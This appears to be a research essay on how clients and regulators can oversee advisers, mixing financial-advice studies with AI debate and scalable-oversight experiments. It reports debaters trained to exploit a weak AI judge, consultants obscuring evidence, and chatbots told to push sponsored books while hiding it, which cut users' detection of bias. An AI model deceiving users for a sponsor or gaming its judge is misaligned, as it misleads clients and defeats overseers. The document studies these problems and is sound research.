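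One group saw ordinary scams. The other three saw versions the researchers improved with AI tools, for example by polishing the language or adding a video of a supposed expert. Participants put an average of $4,361 into the ordinary scams and $5,328 into the improved ones, 22% more. They had to invest all of the money, so dividing it equally among the six posts would have put $5,000 into scams. People who saw the improved scams did slightly worse than that.

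One of these three groups first saw a post from a trusted source that gave an example of a scam and listed common warning signs. The post reduced the amount invested in scams by 10%, to $4,771. People had to invest everything and could only move money from one post to another, so general suspicion can't explain the reduction. They must have become somewhat better at telling scams from legitimate investments. We can't tell from this experiment whether the warning would also put people off legitimate investments if they were free to keep their cash.

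Another group used a simulated browser plug-in that flagged suspicious posts in yellow or red and estimated the chance that each was a scam. The flags reduced the amount invested in scams by 31%, to $3,682. They also reduced the chance of investing in at least one scam by 18%, while the prior warning reduced it by 4%.

The researchers also broke the amounts down by participants' scores on three questions about finance. The table shows the average amount invested in the improved scams.

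| Correct answers | No help | Prior warning | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,789 | $4,613 (−20%) | $3,888 (−33%) |
| 1 | $5,589 | $4,829 (−14%) | $4,129 (−26%) |
| 2 | $5,091 | $4,884 (−4%) | $3,797 (−25%) |
| 3 | $5,379 | $4,589 (−15%) | $3,090 (−43%) |

People with little financial knowledge seem to have gained about as much as anyone from the prior warning, and they gained substantially from the flags. Only about 40 people in each group got no answers right, so the exact percentages are unreliable. These results are still more encouraging than the evidence on explanations and uncertainty, perhaps because people can use a flag without financial knowledge.

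A warning works best just before people need it. The Behavioural Insights Team cites an American study from 2021 in which short videos reduced people's willingness to invest in frauds by 44%. The effect faded over six months, but a second lesson strengthened it again. People with higher financial literacy benefited more. In another study, interactive training made people 5% to 15% better at telling scams from legitimate messages, but the improvement had disappeared ten days later. A saver who takes a course on fund fees at 30 may not remember much of it when choosing a pension at 50.

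After the event, authorities can also warn people who probably need it. From 2013 to 2017, the government of Western Australia monitored money transfers for signs of fraud and wrote to likely victims, explaining its suspicions. Of those who received a letter, 73% stopped sending money and 13% sent less. Some would have stopped anyway, but the recipients had missed the signs of fraud themselves, and the letters did not require them to spot any.

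The flags in the Ontario experiment worked better than the prior warning, but participants seem to have avoided flagged posts about equally whether or not the flag was right. So the flags don't appear to have worked by making people better judges of investments. One of the three legitimate posts contained a common feature of scams, and the plug-in flagged it too. The published averages imply that this post attracted about $1,057. Without flags, the legitimate posts attracted an average of $1,557 each, so if this one was typical, its flag reduced investment in it by 32%, compared with 31% for the scams.

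How serious the flag was also made little difference to how much people invested. Red flags meant a risk above 70% and yellow flags a risk of 40% to 70%, but people put about $2,400 into the red posts and $2,300 into the yellow ones. In effect, they deferred to the plug-in, which helped them because it had flagged every scam and only one legitimate post. If it had missed a scam, the absence of a flag might have made that scam more attractive, since people put about $2,631 into each of the two unflagged posts.

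## Second advisers, debate and assisted checking

A client who gets an explanation or a warning is still judging a single adviser's recommendation, but could also ask a second adviser. Suppose the first adviser recommends an index fund that charges 0.55%, and the second objects that another fund holds the same shares and charges 0.05%. The client could not have worked this out alone, but now knows that the disagreement is about fees. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, relies on the same idea that people who can't produce an answer may still be able to judge a disagreement about it.

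Debate between advisers works only if they do not make the same mistakes, the truth is easier to defend than the error, and the client can follow the point in dispute. Advisers who make the same mistakes will agree on the wrong answer, leaving the client no disagreement to judge.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose two advisers each choose between the same two funds, and each is wrong with probability *e*. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the advisers always make the same ones. They then disagree in a share

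*g* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

of cases. The client follows them when they agree, and picks the right side of a disagreement with probability *j*. Someone who always followed the first adviser would be right in half of the disagreements, so the second adviser raises the share of right choices by (*j* − ½)*g*.

In the first video experiment, where one adviser was always right and the other wrong, *j* was 68% for fund fees and 93% for card debt. The table applies these rates to two advisers who are each right 95% of the time.

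| Correlation between errors | Advisers disagree | Both are wrong | Gain on fund fees | Gain on card debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 1.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The gains are small, but they are positive even on fund fees, where clients with only one adviser this accurate would do better never to overrule it. When the second adviser disagrees, the chance that the first is wrong rises from 5% to 50%, so anyone who can pick the right adviser more than half the time benefits.

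This assumes that the advisers are equally good. If the second is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, the first is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A client who picks the right side 68% of the time would then make the right choice in 92% of cases, down from 95% with the first adviser alone. That client would do better to ignore the second adviser, but few clients know which adviser is better.

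### Advisers who make the same mistakes

Human advisers in the same market often have the same incentives. When Anagol and colleagues sent auditors who needed term insurance to Indian agents, 74% of the agents recommended only whole life policies. If agents' recommendations were independent of each other, about 55% of clients who asked two agents would be recommended only whole life, as would about 40% of those who asked three.

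Second opinions could also make the first adviser more honest, because an adviser who recommends a poor plan risks losing the sale if a rival sees it. Take the adviser who earns €100 for selling a poor pension contract and €40 for a good one. If a share *s* of clients show the poor contract to an honest second adviser and then refuse it, while the rest accept it, offering it earns an average of €100(1 − *s*) per client. The good contract pays better only if *s* exceeds 60%. In the German survey, most people who had taken advice on a subsidised pension had received fewer than two written offers, and Indian agents gave much the same advice when a client mentioned a rival. The threat of a second opinion seems too weak to keep advisers honest in these markets.

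Asking a second chatbot costs almost nothing, so second opinions could become much more common. But the second chatbot may have learned the same mistakes as the first. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems' errors may be more correlated than people's, because the systems can share training data, training methods and even weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The paper does not measure this correlation.

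The chatbots that Ross and Lo tested all relied heavily on the client's stated appetite for risk when recommending portfolios. So an older client who asked two of them could easily get two portfolios that take little account of age, and would probably find the agreement reassuring.

### The first experiments

Early work on scalable oversight tested whether people could get good answers from an unreliable model just by questioning it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called "sandwiching", in which the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The researchers then judge the participants' answers against the experts' answers.

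The participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams. People alone and the model alone each scored 57%, while people who could question the model scored 75%. Other participants answered questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to look through. People alone scored 49%, the model alone 59% and people with the model 77%.

These results come from four people on each task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group of five. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This helped them learn what worked, but no real client gets that feedback. They could still be badly overconfident. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

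The first tests of debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 people 90 seconds with a long story and a question about it. People were more accurate when they also saw short extracts that a writer had picked out, but adding an argument for each answer did not improve accuracy further. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

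One explanation was that nobody had answered the other side's points. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding counter-arguments, and allowed five minutes per judgment. People were right 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Debate against consultancy

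In later experiments, the judge could not read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them university debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story and reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with AI debaters and human judges.

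Two more recent experiments dealt with claims about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half of its judges began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The table shows how often human judges were right.

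| Experiment | Subject | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | hidden story | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | little-known science | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

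Judges were correct about ten percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy in all four, but overall accuracy varied a lot. Consultancy helped judges considerably with the hidden stories, even when the consultant was wrong half of the time, whereas it didn't help at all with the real-world claims. The judges of the stories lacked only the text, so a debater could settle the question by showing them the right passage. The saver's problem seems closer to the real-world claims, because the fees are already public and the difficulty is knowing what they mean.

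Carro's result for the debate group alone is also weaker than it looks. The group began at 41%, so guessing after reading the debate would have raised it to about 50%, and the final 58% is only about one and a half standard errors above that. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Based on the published percentages, the three groups together rose from about 48% to 59%, which is hard to attribute to chance.

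Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy: 63% of people chose correctly before it and 62% after. Combining the separate verdicts of each group's members, with more weight on the confident ones, gave the correct choice 65% of the time. A single client gets no benefit from combining verdicts, but a developer who collects ratings from many users could.

#### Persuasive debaters

Skilled persuaders seem less dangerous when they face an opponent. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' human sessions, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence,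 which a better consultant would do more often.

This depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Michael and colleagues put it, following the original proposal for debate. Fund fees are an awkward case, because the argument for high fees, "you get what you pay for", is short and familiar, while the client has to understand how index funds work to follow the rebuttal.

The judge may also carry out a check wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal guarantees for debate treat human judgments as correct by definition. Its own analysis uses separate rates for how often the check passes a false claim and how often the person gets the check wrong. Suppose a fee comparison misses 5% of bad funds when done properly, but the saver misreads it 30% of the time. Up to 35% of bad recommendations could then pass the check. Repeating the comparison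 helps if the saver was careless, but not if the saver thinks high fees are a sign of quality.

Training could make debaters more useful to the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to win debates with models trained to argue one side alone. In both cases judges saw one argument for each answer, and they were more accurate when the arguments came from the models trained to debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games in which debate had the best success rate for a given gap in ability, though all the methods did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

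#### Why consultancy is easy to beat

A client who deferred to the consultant in these experiments would have been right half the time. Real advisers are usually right more often than that, so debate has to make clients more accurate than they would be if they deferred to a good adviser.

Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, and the client reads a debate between the adviser and an opponent whose job is to argue the other side. The opponent always objects, so the disagreement carries no information, unlike a real second opinion. If the client picks the right side of debates 88% of the time, as Khan's judges did, and thinks the adviser lost, the odds that the adviser is right fall from 19 to 1 to

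19 × 12/88 ≈ 2.6 to 1.

The client should still follow the adviser unless the adviser lost the debate unusually clearly. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, though, losing lowers the odds that its advice is correct from 3 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1, and the client should reject the advice. Debate of this kind is therefore most useful to a client when the adviser is mediocre or has no known record.

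In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but they acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak comparison. When the judge had the same text as the debaters, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

They also tried "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as a real adviser does. The judges believed the consultant equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the model had to defend its chosen answer against an opponent, the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones.

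### An adviser that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues tested human judges with an adviser that was usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then answered again, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. The model's answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

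Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. If they had followed the model every time, it would have been 75%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how participants did when the model was right and when it was wrong. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was wrong, a detection rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Their *d′* was therefore about 0.6, slightly lower than in the trial run on fund fees. At these rates, users who judge the advice themselves do better than users who always accept it only if the model is right less than about 68% of the time.

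Even the 38% overstates participants' ability to oversee the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to believe it. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Newer models' replies will contain fewer of these clues.

#### Reading both sides first

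Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. They were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the rest. Deference would have been right 75% of the time, which is clearly better than 69% but too close to 73% to tell apart.

The benefit appeared on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong. If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, the gain on them would be about 16 points. An oversight method should produce this kind of improvement, in which users detect more bad advice and show no sign of rejecting more good advice. But the overall gain could be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers in advance.

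People who read both sides were also less well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched the outcomes less closely. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other participants mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, and the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, that confidence would have worsened their calibration.

#### Online research

The participants may have needed more time and better sources. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, and paid each of them at least $840. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. They then spent around 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written.

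Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by deferring. Part of the problem was the quality of the list, as experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

More worryingly, researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them even when they were wrong. This happened even among those who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people who verify some of them may trust the conclusion more. Our saver could confirm everything an adviser says about the expensive fund's index and holdings without looking at its fee.

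A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the two best scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI answers made anyone less accurate. We also shouldn't expect combining two sources that are each right about three quarters of the time to improve accuracy much, since a client who finds them in conflict has to know which to believe.

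### Knowing when to defer

Recchia and colleagues went back to the earlier conversations to find out why Bowman's participants had beaten their model while Recchia's had not. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the gap was larger in a second dataset. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations should have led to right answers more often, unless people just asked more about hard questions. The researchers suggest that people used a simpler strategy, answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

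A rough calculation supports this. The exam questions had four options, so a score of 57% without help is what we would expect from people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they instead defer on the other 57% of questions, to a model that is right 57% of the time, they will score

43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 76%.

They actually scored 75%. The calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they know the answer to, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others. The model probably does worse on the questions they can't answer, so some useful questioning may also have contributed to the score.

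On the story questions, the same calculation predicts 72%, but people scored 77%, and the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. Instead of simply deferring to the model, several people asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer, then looked it up in the story. This is the most encouraging kind of assisted checking in these experiments, because the model did the searching and the person only had to read. A saver could similarly ask a chatbot where a fund's official documents state its fee, but would still need to know that the fee matters.

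A client who answers what they know and defers to the adviser otherwise is using the adviser sensibly, but isn't really overseeing it. This strategy helps only where the client knows something the model does not. With a model that is right on 95% of the exam questions, the strategy would add about two points.

### Splitting the question among specialists

There may be no one person who can check a recommendation that draws on several fields, but a specialist can often say that an answer from their own field is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to measure how accurate an AI system is.

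The method works as follows:

1. Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field.
2. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in that specialist's field is the right one.
3. If the specialist says no, the researchers record that answer as ruled out.
4. They count how often the AI system avoided the answer that the specialist had ruled out.

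The ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. When the AI is wrong, it has therefore chosen the ruled-out answer in one case out of *K* − 1. If it avoids the ruled-out answer in a share *q* of all cases, its accuracy is

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose each question has four possible answers and the AI picks the ruled-out one 5% of the time. Then *q* is 95%, and we can calculate the AI's accuracy as 3 × 95% − 2 = 85% without anyone knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

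Partial judgments contain less information than full answers, so the researchers need more of them. If the AI is 85% accurate and each question has four options, they need about 3.4 times as many for an equally precise estimate. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If specialists wrongly rule out the AI's correct answer in 1% of cases, the estimate falls by three percentage points.

The result is a score for the adviser, so a client can't use it to tell whether a particular recommendation is bad, but it would help the client decide whether to defer to the adviser. Yin and colleagues tried the method on financial and medical questions, and also used the estimates to improve AI systems.

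The method suits questions whose possible answers fall into different fields. The saver's two index funds belong to the same field, and anyone who can rule out the expensive fund already knows the answer. The method is more promising for choosing a retirement plan, because a tax specialist could reject one option and a pensions specialist another. The client, who knows their own needs, can also rule out any plan that locks up money they will need in four years.

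Some parts of a problem are still hard to judge after it has been split up. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI systems that do safety research, where people would have to decide whether the evidence shows that a new AI system is safe. Experts could disagree even about one part of that decision, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of safety research. In a family's financial plan, a specialist can check the fees and taxes, but how much risk the family should take is still a matter of judgment.

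Somebody also has to combine the parts. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but rely on the same unnoticed assumption. A retirement plan could have the same weakness if ten favourable analyses all assumed that shares will return as much in future as they did in the past. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If they all depended on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, the chance would be one in ten.

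## Disclosure, legal duties and expert inspection

Second advisers, debates and specialists all leave the client with something to judge. Regulators can take over part of that work by making advisers disclose their conflicts of interest, requiring them to act in the client's interest, or inspecting the advice. A client who reads a disclosure still has to work out how far the conflict has distorted the advice. A legal duty can work even if only a few clients complain, and inspectors can protect clients who never notice a problem.

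### Telling clients about a conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets advisers carry on much as before, but it helps only if clients can estimate how much the conflict has changed the advice and correct for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full figures. The 147 students played either clients, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, or advisers, who could examine it closely. Clients earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate of the jar's value. Some advisers also earned more when the client was accurate, while others earned more when the client guessed too high. In one group, clients saw this conflict disclosed in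 large bold type under the recommendation.

The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's recommendation | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
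| Client's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. Their recommendations exceeded their own private estimates by about $7 when the conflict was disclosed and about $3 when it was hidden. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount their advice, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Clients who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance, but the advice had risen by $4.

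The clients' losses are harder to interpret. With disclosure, their average estimate was within two cents of the true average, because everyone tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset that. They still earned less because their individual estimates varied more. Clients who know that an adviser is biased may not know by how much, so some corrected too little and others too much. Their pay fell by about a fifth, a drop on the edge of statistical significance.

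Cain describes a second experiment that removed the accidental benefit of inflated advice. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses, kept the same adviser for four rounds, and received handwritten disclosures. Clients now discounted the conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but disclosure affected people's earnings in a similar way to the first experiment.

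People also struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain reports, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

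Later work by Sunita Sah with Loewenstein and Cain also found that clients who learned of a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would deny the adviser a payment that both now knew about. The pressure was weaker when clients could decide in private. Someone alone with a chatbot decides in private, so this problem may matter less for AI advisers.

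Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree about disclosure, but argue that it works best in those that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is less reassuring when clients can't judge which advisers deserve a good reputation. A more practical remedy is to show clients unbiased advice as well. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that clients discounted biased advice better when they saw the two side by side, which gave them the information they needed to use the disclosure.

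### Sponsored answers

Chatbots now have actual conflicts of interest. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and expanded them to 31 European markets in August.

An advertisement can appear beside a chatbot's answer without changing it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests how people react to such advertising by keeping the answer fixed and varying where the advertisement appears and whether it is labelled. It is harder for clients to protect themselves if the sponsor influences the answer itself.

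*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Participants chose a book from a real catalogue, knowing they could receive it afterwards. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

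| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

Random choice would give 20%. We would see 61% if about half of the participants took whatever the chatbot promoted and the others chose at random. Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books reduced the figure by 5.7 points. This could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, which would still be less than a third of the chatbot's influence.

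A participant's detection score is the share of the products they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero. The score probably understates what the labelled group knew, as Salvi and colleagues suspect that some participants saw the labels but didn't consider labelled promotion bias.

Ignoring the label also did these readers little harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average, and people kept them instead of a $1 bonus about as often as they kept other books. A sponsored fund will often be worse than an unsponsored one, because a company that pays for recommendations will probably recover the money from its clients. Savers would have a better reason to heed a label, but the experiment gives little reason to think that most of them would.

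When the chatbot was told to conceal its aims, it persuaded fewer people, but its bias was harder to detect. Only 15% of participants in that group reported any bias. A company worried about complaints might accept lower sales in exchange for being detected less often.

*Just Ask for a Table* tested what users can do to protect themselves. It builds on an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle instruction from the company running the chatbot, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The most effective countermeasure, a short request for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten openly available models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. This defence takes very little effort, but users have to suspect a problem and know to ask for a table. Developers could show such a table by default, and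 regulators could require it where a sponsor pays.

### A duty to act in the client's interest

A fiduciary duty legally requires an adviser to put the client's interests first. An adviser who breaks it can be liable for the client's losses. Two American studies measured how this duty affected sales of annuities, insurance contracts that people use to save for retirement and turn their savings into income.

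In 2016 the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers who advise on retirement savings to a fiduciary standard. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling expensive annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. A federal court struck the rule down in 2018, so much of this drop came from firms preparing for a duty that never fully took effect.

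A study of one national proposal can't easily rule out other changes in the market at the same time. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, had a better comparison. Some state courts had ruled that brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty, while others had not. Advisers who were also registered as investment advisers owed this duty under federal law everywhere. The researchers used sales from 2013 to 2015 by one of the five largest annuity companies, looked only at counties along borders between states with different rules, and calculated

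(brokers with the duty − brokers without it) − (dual-registered advisers in the same two groups of states).

The second difference removes whatever else varies across the border, such as local incomes, provided it affects both kinds of adviser equally.

Brokers with the duty sold annuities whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points higher. That is half the fee gap between the saver's two index funds, so it would add up over a working life. But there were also 16% fewer brokerage firms where the duty applied.

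The researchers found evidence that advice improved under fiduciary rules, so the duty must have changed how some advisers behaved. If the rules only added paperwork and drove firms out, as opponents argue, some products would disappear from the market but no better ones would appear. In the researchers' model, most firms facing only a higher cost of bad advice would improve their advice rather than leave, and closures come mainly from the fixed costs of complying. Stricter duties would improve advice further and close more firms.

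Most clients don't know whether their adviser owes them this duty. It can still protect them because advisers don't know which client will complain. Take the adviser who earns €100 for selling a poor pension contract and €40 for a good one, and suppose every client accepts either. If each successful complaint costs the adviser €5,000, the good contract becomes more profitable once 1.2% of clients with poor contracts complain successfully, since

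€100 − 1.2% × €5,000 = €40.

Second opinions would have had to reach 60% of clients to have the same effect. In the Australian shadow shopping study, at best 12% of clients recognised a poor plan. Even at that rate, one successful complaint from every ten clients who recognised one would be enough. The calculation is much less favourable for faults that almost nobody notices, such as an extra 0.5% in fees.

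### Banning commission

Regulators can also remove the adviser's reason to recommend the worse product. The United Kingdom stopped advisers from taking commission on new retail investment sales at the end of 2012. The Netherlands banned commission on complex products, including mortgages and life insurance, from January 2013. Clients in both countries now pay their advisers directly.

Early British reviews found that sales moved away from the products that had paid the most commission, which is what a ban should achieve. The evidence is weaker than in the annuity study because each ban covered the whole country at once, so there were no similar advisers outside the ban to compare. Britain raised the qualifications advisers needed at the same time, so we can't attribute every departure from the profession to the loss of commission.

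The main objection is that people with small savings lose access to advice. Suppose a financial plan takes £1,500 worth of an adviser's time. With a 3% commission, the adviser earns £9,000 from a client who invests £300,000 and £300 from one who invests £10,000, so the richer client subsidises the poorer one's advice. With a flat fee of £1,500, the richer client pays 0.5% of the investment and the poorer one 15%. Few people would pay that, and fewer than one in ten UK adults now take regulated financial advice in a given year.

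How much the poorer client loses depends on the advice they would have received. They may be better off without the meeting if an agent on commission would have sold them an unsuitable policy, but perhaps not if the adviser would have told them to pay off their credit card first.

AI advisers could largely solve this problem, because answering one more small saver costs almost nothing. But developers still have to pay for their computers, and if fund companies pay them for recommendations, commission will in effect return. Regulators could forbid payments that depend on what the chatbot recommends but still allow subscriptions and separate advertisements.

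### When inspectors have fewer resources

Inspectors can examine advice without waiting for a client to complain. In the United States, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act moved responsibility for mid-sized investment advisers from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the national regulator, to the states. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019), Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar used this change to measure the effects of supervision.

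The firms that moved each managed between $25 million and $100 million. Client complaints against them rose by 30 to 40% of the usual rate, relative to the change at similar firms that stayed with the SEC. If 10 advisers in 1,000 would normally have drawn a complaint, about 13 or 14 did. Complaints rose more where state regulators had fewer resources, and among advisers with past complaints, more conflicts of interest or less competition.

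More complaints could also mean that clients found it easier to complain. Reuter (2018), discussing the study, points out that a new regulator may change how often misconduct is detected and how often people report misconduct that didn't happen. In an early summary, *Who Should Regulate Financial Advisors?*, Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar argue that misconduct itself increased. Their evidence is that the effect was strongest at firms far from the regulator's office. An early draft, *Investment Adviser Regulatory Jurisdiction and Reported Misconduct* (2017), adds that the average compensation awarded doubled, which an increase in trivial complaints would not explain.

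The true effect may be larger, because complaints count only the misconduct that somebody noticed.

### The Schwab case

In June 2022, three subsidiaries of the American broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million over their robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. The software, advertised as having no advisory fees and no hidden fees, kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab claimed from March 2015 to November 2018 that it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash. But the SEC found that, by Schwab's own analyses, the cash would make clients less money for the same risk under most market conditions.

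The cost of a cash holding depends on what the client would have held instead. Suppose a robo-adviser keeps 10% of a $50,000 account in cash at 0.5% interest, while the rest earns 6%. (These are not Schwab's figures.) In the first year, the client gives up

$5,000 × (6% − 0.5%) = $275.

That is 0.55% of the account, the same as the annual charge on the saver's expensive index fund. If the cash share stays at 10%, the client has about $85,000 after ten years instead of $89,500.

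Part of this is the price of safety, since cash doesn't fall when markets do. The SEC objected that clients could have earned more without taking more risk. If a different mix of investments could have earned 2.5% on that $5,000 instead of 0.5%, while keeping the whole portfolio equally risky, the avoidable cost is $100 a year. A bank that lends the $5,000 at 3% and pays the client 0.5% keeps $125 a year, the same as an openly stated fee of 0.25% on the whole account.

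Clients could see the cash in their accounts, but not Schwab's internal analyses. The SEC says that its San Francisco office's examinations of the Schwab companies contributed to the investigation, and its economists also helped. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reports that a judge dismissed a client class action over the same product six days before the SEC's order. Courts can dismiss lawsuits for procedural reasons, so the dismissal doesn't show that the clients had no valid complaint.

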